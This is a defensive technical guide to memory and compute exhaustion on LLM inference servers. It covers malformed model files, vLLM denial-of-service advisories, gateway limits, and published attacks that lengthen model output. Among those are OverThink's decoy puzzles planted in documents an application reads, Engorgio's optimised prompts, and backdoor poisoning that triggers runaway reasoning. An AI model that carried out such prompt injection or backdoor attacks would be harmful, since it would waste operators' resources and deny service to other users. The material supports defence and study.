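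### Checking a file before allocating memory

An operator who accepts files from other people can catch most false sizes with a small program that reads only the header. The program must not call the ordinary loader, because if that loader is vulnerable, a malicious file will crash the checker too. A shape bomb is harmless in storage until something loads it, so the check must run before any automatic step that opens the file, such as conversion, testing or preview generation.

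The program first rejects files larger than the largest model the server is meant to hold. While reading the header, it keeps a running count of the bytes that remain, as llama.cpp does. When the header gives the number of items in a list, the program checks that the remaining bytes could hold that many. In current GGUF files, each string begins with an eight-byte length, so if only 900 bytes remain, a list of strings cannot have more than 112 entries. The program can refuse a larger count before allocating memory for the list.

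Fixed limits on counts and nesting catch headers that are too complicated. GGUF arrays have at most four dimensions. A model with eight billion parameters typically has a few hundred arrays, so a limit of 100,000 leaves room for much larger models. Nesting matters in HDF5, where groups can contain other groups, and in the text headers of other formats. A loader that recurses into every level can exhaust the call stack. Aikido (2026), a security vendor, classified the first Keras flaw partly as uncontrolled recursion of this kind. The check should also refuse links to other files, because they lead to unchecked data.

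The program then calculates the size of each array by multiplying its dimensions. This can go wrong, because a 64-bit number can hold values only up to about 18 quintillion. For example, the result of multiplying 4,294,967,296 by itself in 64-bit arithmetic wraps round to zero, so the array appears to need no memory. The program can avoid this by dividing the permitted maximum by each dimension before it multiplies, or by using a language such as Python, whose integers grow as needed.

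For GGUF and safetensors, the calculated size must match the space between the start and end of the array's data, apart from any padding. The arrays must not overlap, and their total size must not exceed the size of the file. For HDF5, the program can compare the declared size with the stored size and refuse extreme ratios, as Keras now does. It can also compare each shape with the one that the model's layers require, which is a stronger test because the model's design determines the correct shape. But the description of the layers usually comes from the same author as the weights, and a library may allocate memory for the layers before it reads any weights, so the description needs the same size limits.

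Finally, the program adds up the sizes of all the arrays and compares the total with the memory budget. The budget has to cover the loader's peak memory use, which can be much larger than the finished model. If a loader reads 16 GB of two-byte weights into host memory and then converts them to four-byte numbers, it briefly holds both copies, which take up 48 GB. On the example server, which has 44 GB free, even a legitimate file would then fail to load. An operator can measure the peak with a trusted file of the same format and use the ratio of peak memory to total array size to estimate the peak for other files.

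For GGUF files, *gguf-parser-go* can do part of this work by reading the header and reporting the file's size, number of parameters and estimated memory use. Such a tool also parses untrusted files, so it needs testing with malformed headers before an operator relies on it.

### Loading in a separate process

The Keras and Ollama cases suggest that a header check will sometimes miss something, so the first full load should run in a process that can fail without affecting anyone. A small supervising program starts the loader as a separate process with a memory limit (see "Enforcing limits from outside the process, and restarting after a kill" for how to set it). If the loader exceeds the limit, the kernel kills it, while the inference engine and the supervisor keep running.

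The ceiling should be slightly above the budgeted peak. With an expected peak of 32 GB on the example server, a ceiling of 36 GB leaves some room for error and still protects the 20 GB that other programs use. Only one such load can run at a time, because two could use 72 GB together. The loader also needs a deadline, since a heavily compressed file can keep a processor busy for a long time without using much memory.

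When the loader exits with code 137, the supervisor should set the file aside for a person to examine instead of retrying automatically, because repeated retries can occupy the checking machine indefinitely. A kill does not prove that the file is malicious, but comparing its declared and stored sizes usually shows whether that is likely. If the sizes match, the file is probably a legitimate model that is too large for the machine.

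After a successful load, the process can write the weights to a new safetensors file, which the inference engine loads in place of the original. The engine never reads the untrusted header, but writing the second copy takes extra time and disk space. Where conversion is impractical, the supervisor can record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and let the engine load only files with a recorded hash, so that no one can replace the file between the check and the load.

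Loading the model in the separate process does not fully test GPU memory, because the engine also needs room for a key-value cache and working space. Starting the engine on a spare GPU with the real settings tests these too. If there is no spare GPU, the operator can run this trial when traffic is low, before the new model receives any requests.

### Memory failures without an attacker

Most operators will run into these errors through ordinary mistakes long before anyone attacks them, most often by choosing a model that is too large. Ollama recommends at least 8 GB of RAM for models with 7 billion parameters, 16 GB for 13 billion and 32 GB for 33 billion. These figures apply to files at reduced precision, such as Ollama's 4.1 GB version of Mistral 7B. At two bytes per weight, the same model would take about 14 GB and would not fit in the recommended 8 GB.

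A memory check before loading lets the software reject an oversized model with a clear error message. The Nvidia forum post *How to control amount of shared memory available to LLM on Jetson* describes an attempt to run a 65 GB model on a small computer whose processor and GPU share memory. Ollama refused to load the model, reporting that it needed 61.4 GiB of system memory, more than was available. On such machines, GPU allocations reduce the memory left for everything else, so separate budgets for host and GPU memory do not work.

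An oversized context setting can make loading fail even if the model file has not changed. Ollama reserves the cache when it loads the model, so four parallel requests to the example model take 2 GiB at the default context of 4,096 tokens. If someone raises the context to 131,072 tokens so that users can submit whole books, the same four requests need 64 GiB, four times as much as the weights. vLLM reports an error at startup if its cache cannot hold one request of the maximum length. Lowering the context or the number of parallel requests solves the problem without switching to a smaller model.

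Several models that would each fit in memory alone can also fill it together. By default, Ollama keeps a model loaded for five minutes after its last request, so a user who tries three models in a row may have all three in memory. An update can cause a similar overlap if the operator starts the new copy of an engine before stopping the old one, because the machine then holds both sets of weights for a few minutes. An engine that spreads a model over several GPUs may also start one loading process per GPU. If four processes each read a whole 16 GB file into their own host memory, they need 64 GB in total.

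Some loaders map the file into memory and let the operating system fetch pieces as needed. This reduces the problem because all the processes can share one copy. The kernel can also discard mapped pieces, since it can read them again from disk, so mapped weights are much less likely to get a process killed than weights that a program has copied into its own memory. Monitoring tools sometimes count mapped pieces as used memory, which can make a healthy server look nearly full.

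Upgrading the engine can also raise or lower the amount of memory the same model needs. Ollama 0.40.17 fixed two faults that had stopped models from loading on some machines whose processor and GPU share memory, according to Releasebot. The previous release reduced one model's memory use on Apple computers by about 27 GiB. An operator should therefore measure the loading peak again after each upgrade, before the new version serves users.

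## Checking a request before it reaches the model

Along with a prompt, the sender of a request can set options such as how many alternative answers to write or what format they must follow. vLLM's API server, which receives requests, handles these options on the CPU and in host memory before the GPU starts work. An extreme value can therefore exhaust the server before the model writes any tokens, and a token cap does not prevent this.

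vLLM's published security advisories describe several such flaws in enough detail to follow them step by step. The number of advisories partly reflects how closely people have examined the program, so it is poor evidence that vLLM is less safe than other engines.

### One number that stopped the whole server

vLLM accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, in which an option called `n` sets how many answers the model writes to the same prompt. A developer might ask for five and keep the best. OSV's *vLLM*, an advisory on CVE-2026-34756, explains what happened when a request asked for an enormous number.

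The API server checked only that `n` was an integer. When it converted the request into the engine's internal settings, a second check rejected values below 1 but set no maximum. The engine then ran a loop that copied the request once for each of the `n` answers and passed each copy on for scheduling. A large enough `n` produced millions of copies, and host memory use grew by gigabytes per second until the out-of-memory killer terminated vLLM. On the example server with 44 GB of free host memory, growth of 2 GB per second would end the process in 22 seconds.

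Other users lost service before the memory ran out. vLLM's API server handles all its connections in one thread with an event loop, which switches to another task only when the current one has to wait for something. The copying loop never had to wait, so it kept the thread busy and nobody else received a reply. The server also stopped answering liveness probes, the regular checks a container system uses to find out whether a program still works, and this can trigger a restart (see "Enforcing limits from outside the process, and restarting after a kill").

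The advisory describes the attacker as unauthenticated, but its severity score is calculated for an attacker with an ordinary user account. Both can be right, because vLLM requires no API key unless the operator sets one. NVD's *CVE-2026-34756 Detail* (2026), published on 6 April, lists all versions from 0.1.0 up to the fix in 0.19.0 as vulnerable.

vLLM now refuses a request before it reaches the engine if `n` exceeds a maximum, according to vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators. The default maximum is 16,384, which protects host memory much better than it protects GPU time. With the token cap of 4,000 from the budget, a request for 16,384 answers could produce 65.5 million tokens. At the example prices that would cost about $98, and without a deadline it would keep all 32 places in the batch busy for more than 11 hours.

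The guide suggests a maximum of 64 or 128 answers per request for public servers. Even 64 full-length answers would cost 38 cents, more than the example quota of 25 cents a day. A chat program normally shows one answer to each question, so its operator can set the maximum to 1.

Zyz3366 (2026), in *vllm-project vllm 0.19.0 Denial of Service*, reported that values of `n` within the new limit could still severely slow the service for other users, and that an option that returns the probabilities of alternative tokens could do the same. VulDB, a vulnerability database, accepted the report as CVE-2026-9540, although this does not mean that vLLM's developers agreed with it. The complaint is plausible given the arithmetic above, because a maximum that prevents a crash can still be far too high for a shared server.

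### Lists of prompts and attachments

A sender can multiply the work without raising `n`. One of vLLM's interfaces accepts a list of prompts in a single request, and the server created a separate engine request for each item. OSV's *vLLM* (2026), the advisory on CVE-2026-73559, describes lists of tens or hundreds of thousands of very short prompts, each asking for one answer of one token. Although every individual value is as small as possible, the server still has to prepare and schedule each prompt and reserve a place for its result, which uses up processor time, host memory and places in the engine's queue.

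Suppose an attacker sends 100,000 one-token prompts in a single request. At the example prices, the tokens cost about 20 cents, so the request would fit within one user's daily quota. *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the sender as an authenticated client and lists 0.26.0 as the fixed version. The researcher who reported the flaw recommended limiting the number of prompts before the server starts to process them, and limiting the total number of engine requests that one web request can create. The total needs its own limit because each prompt can ask for several answers, so a maximum of 64 prompts and 64 answers per prompt would still allow 4,096 answers.

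Some requests also contain images, sound or embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its input. An embedding can arrive in a sparse format, which stores only the nonzero numbers and declares the dimensions of the full array. According to vLLM's guide, a few hundred bytes in this format can expand to hundreds of gigabytes, so a sender can deliver a shape bomb in an ordinary request. vLLM now checks the declared size before expanding the array and refuses anything above 2 GiB by default. Even at that limit, 32 simultaneous requests would need 64 GiB, as much memory as the example server has.

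Images and audio pose the same problem because their compressed files can be far smaller than the decoded data. vLLM limits the number of pixels in an image and both the duration and the decoded size of audio. The limit on decoded size is necessary because the duration depends on the sample rate in the file's header, which an attacker can inflate to make a long recording appear short.

If a request gives the address of an image instead of the image itself, the server has to download it. By default, vLLM waits five seconds for an image and, according to its *Environment Variables*, quadruples the wait with each retry. A web server that never finishes sending could hold the request for at least 105 seconds over three attempts, more than half of the three-minute deadline in the budget. The operator can restrict downloads to a list of approved domains, and a text-only service can refuse attachments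 altogether.

### Caches that grow with every new format

Programs often need a model's answer in a fixed format. As Red Hat (2025) explains, a vLLM request can specify the format with a JSON schema, which lists the answer's fields and their types, or a regular expression, a pattern such as "four digits, a hyphen, two digits". It can also use a grammar, for example for database queries. A library, which vLLM calls a backend, compiles this description into a form that shows which tokens the model may write next. Compilation takes time, so the backends cached each result for reuse.

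The Outlines backend kept its cache on disk without a size limit. GCVE's *vLLM denial of service via outlines unbounded cache on disk* (2025) describes an attacker who sends many very short requests, each with a different schema, until the disk is full. The severity score is based on an attacker with an ordinary account. Choosing another backend did not protect the server, because a sender could select Outlines in the request. Outlines offered no way to limit the cache, so vLLM 0.8.0 turned the cache off by default. This flaw, CVE-2025-29770, affected only vLLM's older engine, V0.

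A month later, the same fault was disclosed in XGrammar, vLLM's default backend, which kept its cache in host memory. CVE-2025-32381 affected both the old and the new vLLM engine, and OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache* (2025) lists no workaround except keeping untrusted users away from the API. According to OSV's *xgrammar Vulnerable to Denial of Service (DoS) by abusing unbounded cache* (2025), XGrammar 0.1.18 kept the cache but limited its size, and vLLM adopted this fix in version 0.8.4.

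This attack is slow, and no single request looks suspicious. If each compiled schema took 1 MB, an attacker would need about 44,000 requests to fill the 44 GB of free memory on the example server. At two requests a second, that would take about six hours. A badly designed application could also fill the memory by accident, for example if it put the current time or a customer's number into each schema, because every request would then need a new entry.

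A cache with a maximum size has to remove old entries, usually the least recently used. vLLM's optional cache for downloaded media does this, with a 5 GB limit and a 24-hour lifetime for each file. An attacker can still flood a cache of compiled formats with useless entries and push out other users' formats, which the server then has to recompile. The size limit is still worthwhile because it turns a crash into a delay, as long as each compilation also has a time limit.

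### Templates supplied by the sender

A language model reads a conversation as a single text, with markers that show who wrote each part. A chat template tells the server how to build this text. vLLM's templates use Jinja, a language for generating text, which supports loops. Until version 0.11.0, the sender of a request could supply their own template. A short template with one 10,000-step loop inside another performs 100 million steps. According to Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the advisory on CVE-2025-61620, such a template could exhaust the processor, host memory or both. Anyone allowed to set the template options could send one.

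Even with the template option forbidden, a sender could still supply a template through a second option, which passed extra settings to the template. The server added these settings after its own, and a setting with the same name replaced the original, so the sender's template overrode the server's. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* lists 0.5.1 as the first vulnerable version and 0.11.0 as the fixed one.

vLLM 0.11.0 still accepted unchecked names among the extra settings. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* (2025) describes a second way to misuse them, CVE-2025-62426. Any user with access to the API could switch on tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, at a point where the server did not expect it. Tokenization there occupied the event loop until it finished, so a very long text blocked everyone else's requests, much as the copying loop had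 done. The advisory suggests either locking this setting to "off" or checking the sender's settings against those the template uses before applying them. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the vulnerability.

### Regular expressions without a time limit

Some short regular expressions take an extremely long time to compile. A compiler may turn the pattern into a table of states, each representing the possible ways to complete the text so far. For some patterns, each additional element doubles the number of states, so 30 elements can produce more than a billion.

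GitLab's *vLLM allows clients to crash the openai server with invalid regex* (2025) describes an earlier, simpler flaw, CVE-2025-48943, in which an invalid regular expression crashed the server. The slow patterns are valid, so checking for errors does not stop them. GitLab's *vLLM* (2026) describes CVE-2026-55574, which affected both XGrammar and Outlines. vLLM passed the sender's expression to XGrammar without checking it. For Outlines, it refused certain constructions but did not estimate how much computation the rest would need. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55574*, a single request could occupy an inference worker indefinitely, and the flaw is scored as exploitable without an account.

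vLLM 0.24.0 put a time limit on these compilations. That is safer than a list of forbidden patterns, because different compilers slow down on different patterns. The example in GitLab's entry, a repeated group inside another repetition, is best known for slowing programs that match text by trial and error. It does not by itself produce a large table of states. An operator who forbade only that construction could easily miss others.

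The fix also missed a third backend, lm-format-enforcer. OSV's *vLLM* (2026), the August 2026 advisory on CVE-2026-73556, describes the same attack through this backend, again without a login. The attack used up a processor core and stalled requests for structured output. Version 0.26.0 added the missing protection. An operator who uses only one backend can reduce this risk by disabling the others.

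A time limit must also stop the compilation, which can otherwise continue in the background and use the same core for hours after the server stops waiting. Python cannot safely end a single thread from outside, so the most dependable method is to compile in a separate process and kill it at the deadline.

### A maximum for every option

The vLLM cases suggest that every option needs a maximum, every cache a size limit, and every compilation a timeout. This applies even to options that seem harmless and interfaces that hardly anyone uses. Another flaw fixed in 0.26.0 affected two "derender" endpoints, which turn lists of tokens back into text. According to NixOS, they processed the sender's data before applying any limits on tokens or response size. vLLM's ordinary server offers these endpoints only if the operator enables a special setting.

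The safest place for the checks is a gateway, a small program that receives requests before the engine does. It can build a new request and copy in only options from an approved list, after checking their values. This would have stopped both template attacks, because a chat service has no reason to pass on the extra settings. A gateway that forwards the original request and tries to remove dangerous options needs a list of every name under which the engine accepts them.

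For the example chat service, the limits can be strict:

| Part of the request | Example limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole request | 256 KB | A prompt of 8,000 English tokens takes about 32 KB |
| Prompts per request | 1 | A person sends one message at a time |
| Answers per prompt | 1 | The chat program shows one answer |
| Token probabilities | None | The chat program does not display them |
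| Output format | Schemas the operator has written | Users have no need to supply their own |
| Compilation of a format | 2 seconds | An ordinary schema should take much less |
| Grammar cache | 512 MB | A few hundred formats at about 1 MB each |
| Chat template | The server's own | It has to match the model |
| Attachments | None | The service handles only text |

A company that sells API access to developers cannot be this strict because its customers need schemas and may want several answers. It has to accept new schemas within limits on length and nesting, compile them in separate processes, and charge for each answer.

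The gateway should compare the request's size with the maximum before it parses the text, and check the options before it counts tokens. Counting tokens takes processor time, so an attacker could otherwise use that check to overload the server. The engine should also enforce its own limits, in case a request bypasses the gateway.

### Refusing a request or reducing it

If a value exceeds its maximum, the server can refuse the request or silently lower the value. vLLM refuses an excessive `n`. It also refuses a prompt that is too long unless the sender has asked for truncation, according to the user forum thread *How to to set sample params default for all requests like "truncate_prompt_tokens"*. The user who started the thread wanted the server to shorten all long texts by default, but was told that no such setting existed.

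Refusing a request that exceeds a limit is usually better than silently reducing it, because the sender learns what went wrong. If a user asks for a summary of a contract and the server drops the last 20 pages, the summary may look complete but omit the termination clause. A program that asks for ten answers and receives four may fail in a way that takes hours to trace. Refusal does reveal the limit to attackers, but they can easily find it by trial. The error message should state the limit, and the server should return HTTP 400 (invalid request) so that a well-written program does not keep retrying.

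The token cap is a reasonable exception. Many programs request a high maximum by default but receive short answers. If the gateway lowers a maximum of 16,000 tokens to 4,000, most of these programs will work as before, whereas refusing their requests would break all of them. If the cap cuts an answer short, the response can indicate that the answer reached its length limit, so the program can tell the user.

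### What API keys and rate limits add

An API key lets the operator identify the sender, apply a quota and block an abuser, but it does not make the sender's requests safe. The severity scores for the flaws in `n`, the grammar caches, the templates and the prompt lists are all based on an attacker who already has an ordinary account, and a stolen key gives an attacker the same access.

vLLM's own key check is also incomplete. It covers addresses beginning with `/v1` and a few similar groups, but leaves others open, including `/invocations`, which reaches the same inference functions. Anyone who can connect to the server can also use `/pause` to stop generation. vLLM's developers therefore advise operators to put a reverse proxy in front of the engine, a server that forwards requests only to permitted addresses. The proxy can also limit the size of HTTP headers, the lines of information that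 precede a request. OSV's *vllm API endpoints vulnerable to Denial of Service Attacks* (2026) describes how a single request with a huge header could exhaust the server's memory without any login. A key cannot prevent that, because the key itself arrives in a header.

The guide leaves rate limits to the proxy as well. A limit on the number of requests is simple and adds almost no overhead. It slows attacks that need many small requests, such as filling a cache. With a limit of ten requests a minute, an attacker with one account would need about three days to send the 44,000 schemas in the earlier example, but an attacker with 100 accounts would need only 44 minutes. A request limit has no effect on an attack that needs only one request, like those on `n` and the prompt lists.

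It also treats a prompt of 50 tokens like one of 100,000. A reply in another forum thread, *It seems that vLLM stops due to prefill*, explains that a very long prompt can slow everyone else. vLLM splits long prompts into pieces and alternates them with other users' answers, but large pieces can still dominate each step. The reply recommends capping each step at 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, which keeps other answers moving but handles long prompts slightly more slowly.

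A token limit measures this work much better. Since the answer's length is still unknown, the gateway has to reserve the maximum and return the unused part afterwards. For a request with several prompts or answers, it has to multiply the token cap by the total number of answers. In the example service, the gateway reserves about 0.6 cents for a typical question that ends up costing 0.1 cents. It would therefore refuse a question that a user with half a cent left could afford, unless it lowers the token cap to fit the remaining quota.

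Token limits do not measure work done outside the model. A slow regular expression, a looping template, or a new schema that fills the cache can occupy a processor core while the sender uses hardly any tokens. Even with a two-second timeout, a user who keeps two such requests running can keep two cores busy all day. The operator can address this by recording processor time for each account, or by suspending a user's access to structured output after several compilations in a row time out.

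## How a model is kept from ending its answer

A request can pass every check at the gateway and still produce an answer that runs until something cuts it off. Since 2021, researchers have published many ways of making models write for too long, which vary widely in the access they need and how well they work on current models.

### The chance of stopping at each step

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 tokens, and the end token is one entry in it. At each decoding step, the model gives every token a score, and the engine converts the scores into probabilities:

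probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens

The engine then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the engine nearly always picks the token with the highest score, and raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. The answer ends when the engine draws the end token.

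If the end token had the same probability p at every step, answers would average 1 ÷ p tokens, just as a die takes six rolls on average to land on a six. With a token cap of B, the average is (1 − (1 − p)^B) ÷ p. The table uses B = 4,000, the token cap from the example budget.

| Probability of the end token at each step | Average length without a cap | Average length with the cap | Answers that reach the cap |
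|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 982 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 3,297 | 67% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 3,921 | 96% |

With this cap, an attacker gains little by pushing the probability far below 0.01 per cent, because most answers already run to the cap.

In real answers the probability of stopping is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and rises where the text could reasonably end. Suppose a model writes sentences of 20 tokens and has a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each one. Its answers average five sentences, or 100 tokens. If something lowers that chance to 2 per cent, they average 50 sentences, or 1,000 tokens, with no change at the other 19 steps in each sentence.

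A reasoning model begins its answer only after producing a marker that closes its reasoning. An attack can also lower the probability of this marker, which prolongs the reasoning but leaves the answer at its normal length. Many services hide the reasoning from the user.

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the end token's probability depends on how its score compares with the average score and on how uncertain the model is about the next token. An attacker can therefore lower the end token's score or make the model less certain. If the end token is one of ten equally likely candidates, its probability is 10 per cent. With 1,000 such candidates, its probability falls to 0.1 per cent, although it still scores as well as any other.

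Some senders can keep a model from ending its answer by setting request options, without a specially written prompt. vLLM's request format has options that make the engine ignore the end token, forbid it until the answer reaches a minimum length, or lower the score of any chosen token. Developers use them for tasks such as measuring speed with fixed-length answers. A gateway can remove these options by copying only approved ones into a new request.

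### Answers that run on and answers that loop

The survey by Zhang and colleagues divides over-long answers into two kinds. In overthinking, the text still serves the task and the model would eventually stop as usual, but it writes far more than needed, for example by checking a simple sum eight times before answering. In unbounded drift, the text no longer follows the task or moves towards an end, as when a model repeats the same sentence until it reaches its output cap.

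An overthinking answer usually looks correct, so users have no reason to complain, and the operator may notice only the higher bill. A drifting answer tends to run until it reaches the token cap and often contains no usable result, but a program can recognise it if the text repeats word for word (see "Ending a generation: token caps, deadlines and loop detection").

Length alone does not distinguish the two kinds, and one can turn into the other. Zhang and colleagues classify such cases by what mainly keeps the answer going, which leaves room for disagreement. For example, they list *ThinkTrap* under overthinking, although that paper describes models entering a "perpetual thinking loop".

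### Why a model repeats itself

A model can often predict the next token correctly by copying earlier text, since a name that appears once is likely to appear again. Researchers have traced much of this ability to induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

According to studies that Zhang and colleagues review, other neurons strengthen this effect. Some in the middle layers detect a repeating pattern, and some in higher layers amplify the copying. Once a model has written the same sentence twice, these circuits make it strongly predict a third repetition, which leaves less probability for the end token.

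Each repetition also makes the next one more likely, and work from 2022 that the survey cites found that this probability rises rapidly once repetition has begun. If the chance of another round settles at 99.9 per cent, the loop lasts about 1,000 rounds on average, or about 20,000 tokens for a 20-token sentence.

Another study in the survey suggests that loops start when a model has no plausible continuation and falls back on repeating earlier text, which is at least predictable. This may be why meaningless prompts, which many attacks use, can push a model into a loop.

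Training probably contributes to repetition loops too. Some researchers have tried penalising repetition during training, or excluding from the training objective any tokens that an induction head could predict by copying. Penalties alone may not correct the underlying bias, according to later work in the survey. Most of this research covers text-only models, so it is less certain that the same circuits explain loops in reasoning models or in models that read images. Researchers know even less about what causes overthinking, because it closely resembles normal reasoning.

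Non-halting queries, which Hammouri and colleagues described in 2025, exploit fixed points, which are states that decoding keeps returning to. At a temperature of zero, the engine always picks the most probable token, so the same input always leads to the same next token. If the model's context window contains nothing but repetitions of one passage, the input is the same after each repetition, and the answer cannot end unless the passage already includes the end token.

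An answer stuck in a loop can continue forever only if the engine discards old text to make room for new text. In vLLM, it ends when it fills the context window. At a higher temperature, the engine may also draw a token that breaks the loop.

### Prompts that suppress the end token

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs chosen to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. Their attack on language models targeted translation models, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. The attack gave these models more work by packing more tokens into a sentence. Later attacks on translation models instead made very small changes to the input that delayed the end of the output.

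Most current language models have no separate reading part, so sponge examples cannot cause extra work there. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, still tried the method on newer models, with mixed results. Under a cap of 1,024 tokens, it raised the average answer length of Alpaca, a fine-tuned model, from 179 tokens to 834. On Orca, another fine-tuned model, the average fell from 286 to 211.

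Dong and colleagues' own attack, Engorgio, lowers the end token's probability directly. It needs white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. The attack starts with random text. It adds up the end token's probability at every position in a sequence as long as the cap allows, then adjusts the text to reduce the total. It also favours text to which the model assigns high probability, so that the long continuation follows naturally from the prompt. After at most 300 rounds of adjustment, the first 32 tokens become the prompt.

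The researchers tested 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, always with a cap on answer length. Answers from Samantha, a fine-tuned model, grew almost 13-fold, from 314 tokens to 3,952, under a cap of 4,096. The increase was much smaller for models that already wrote long answers. LLaMA-2-7B, which had not been fine-tuned to answer briefly, went from 819 tokens to its cap of 1,024.

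Engorgio's success also depended on the temperature. Its prompts drove StableLM to the cap of 1,024 tokens in 98 per cent of trials at 0.1, but in only 33 per cent at 0.7. Adding an instruction to write at length raised the rate at 0.7 to 83 per cent. The engine draws unexpected tokens more often at a higher temperature, and such a token can lead the model away from the output the attacker intended.

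In a test on a rented Hugging Face server, one attacker among ten users, or five among 100, caused long queues. The other users waited much longer for their answers to start, although the model then took the same time to write them. Wang and colleagues found far smaller delays, but their server used continuous batching and had room in the cache.

Miao and colleagues later tested Engorgio on three reasoning models from 2025, using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Engorgio made answers 1.3 times as long on R1-7b (a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1), 1.5 times as long on QwQ-32B, and 3.4 times as long on gpt-oss-20b. These increases are well below the original results. Miao and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and had limited reason to tune Engorgio carefully, but their test is the better guide to how it performs on reasoning models.

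The requirement that an attacker have the weights hardly protects an operator who serves an openly available model. An attacker can download the same weights, prepare a prompt on another machine, and send it to the server as an ordinary request of 32 tokens.

### Stopping habits from training data, and images that cause loops

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to teach a model to follow instructions. It also teaches the model when to stop, because each example normally finishes with the end token. Dong and colleagues point out that Alpaca's training text was cut off at 512 tokens, which may have made the model favour short answers. A fine-tuning script that omits the end token by mistake can produce a model that rarely stops.

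An attacker can keep a model from ending its answer by adding bad examples to its training data. Zhang and colleagues list several such attacks, including Sponge Poisoning, BadReasoner and BadThink. These install a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. BadReasoner and BadThink make a reasoning model think for too long when a prompt contains the trigger, but ordinary questions get ordinary answers, so a trial run with typical prompts would miss the problem. The attacker needs access to the training data or has to persuade the operator to download a poisoned model.

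BitHydra, another attack in the survey, lengthens answers by flipping individual bits of the model's weights. It requires a way to alter the server's memory, which is much harder to get than permission to send a prompt.

Images are easier to adjust than text because an attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter or darker, but can change text only by replacing whole tokens. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which small changes across thousands of pixels make the end token less likely. The altered image may look the same to a person.

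LingoLoop, published in 2025, uses images to make a model keep describing the picture in similar language. RECITE, from the same year, makes the model recall the same visual content repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues class both as unbounded drift. They also mention two slowdown attacks, VLMInferSlow and EO-VLM, that work without access to the model's weights, and another that hides much of the extra computation in tokens the user cannot see. A service that accepts only text avoids all of these attacks.

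### Extra work for reasoning models

Attackers can also make a reasoning model generate longer output by giving it more to think about, without changing how it stops. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) plant difficult puzzles in web pages, documents or code that an application will read on behalf of a user. The planted text gets the model to solve the puzzle but keep it out of the answer. The user receives a correct reply to an ordinary question, while the application's owner pays for the hidden reasoning.

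The attacker needs control of something the application reads, and access to the model, or a similar one, to test puzzles. Problems that people find hard do not necessarily take the most tokens to answer. Three reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1) used an average of about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku, more than twice as many as on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

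Kumar and colleagues report that reasoning grew by factors of up to 13 on FreshQA and 46 on SQuAD, two sets of factual questions, and 12 on MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning. Puzzles in images had less effect, at most 2.7 times. In coding agents, which make many model calls per task, the increase reached 17 times (see "Runaway tool calls and agent loops").

These multipliers matter more on expensive models. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. If a planted Sudoku took that model 21,000 tokens, one question would cost the application's owner about $5.70. A token cap limits this cost but may leave the user without an answer.

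Other researchers had less success with the same attack. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ExtendAttack*, inserted one of the attack's fixed puzzles into programming problems from the HumanEval test. o3-mini's answers grew from 822 tokens to 9,096. The larger o3 apparently ignored the puzzle, and its answers went from 757 tokens to 787. On a harder programming test, two open models wrote longer answers but got only 15 per cent of the problems right, down from about 65, a drop that users would quickly notice.

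Miao and colleagues tried four versions of OverThink on the GSM8K problems. Depending on the model and version, answers ranged from a fifth shorter than normal to 3.4 times the normal length. Kumar and colleagues designed the attack for cases where the model needs outside documents to answer the question, and neither test used that setting. The results still suggest that a model may learn to disregard a puzzle unrelated to the user's question.

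Zhu and colleagues' own attack is harder to disregard because it hides the work inside the question, replacing some characters with numeric codes that the model must decode before it can understand what the user wants. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the model or to a document the model will read. The researchers tested the attack on o3 and o3-mini through OpenAI's official service, and on QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B running on vLLM with a limit of 40,960 tokens for prompt and answer together.

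The attack made o3's answers on HumanEval 2.5 times as long without changing how many problems it solved. On competition mathematics from 2025, its answers grew by only a fifth, because o3 already used more than 10,000 tokens on those questions. The attack added between about 1,200 and 3,600 tokens to o3's average answer on each of the four tests, so the multiplier is large on easy questions mostly because their normal answers are short.

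*CODE* (2026) describes an attack on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a model. The attacker plants contradictory material in the collection, and the model spends extra reasoning on reconciling it. Operators may find it difficult to tell the planted contradictions from the ordinary disagreements between genuine sources in any collection.

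### Searching for prompts through a public interface

*ThinkTrap* measures only the length of the model's answer to each prompt, and searches for the prompt that produces the longest answer.

Trying combinations of 20 tokens at random would take far too many queries, so the attacker searches over lists of only 20 numbers. A fixed random formula turns each list into a longer one that describes a whole prompt, and the attacker matches it to the closest actual tokens in another model's vocabulary, which anyone can download. The attacker sends a group of these prompts, keeps the ones that produced the longest answers, and generates the next group from similar numbers.

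The researchers tested eight models through a commercial routing service, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, a model they call GPT-o4, and Llama 3.2, a small model that does not reason before answering. They limited every answer to 4,096 tokens. For four of the eight, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search used 10,000 output tokens to find a prompt whose answer reached this limit, which cost about ten cents for Gemini. The others needed up to 100,000 tokens. The attack failed on many older models, such as Llama 2, and the researchers think this is because those models cannot write long answers.

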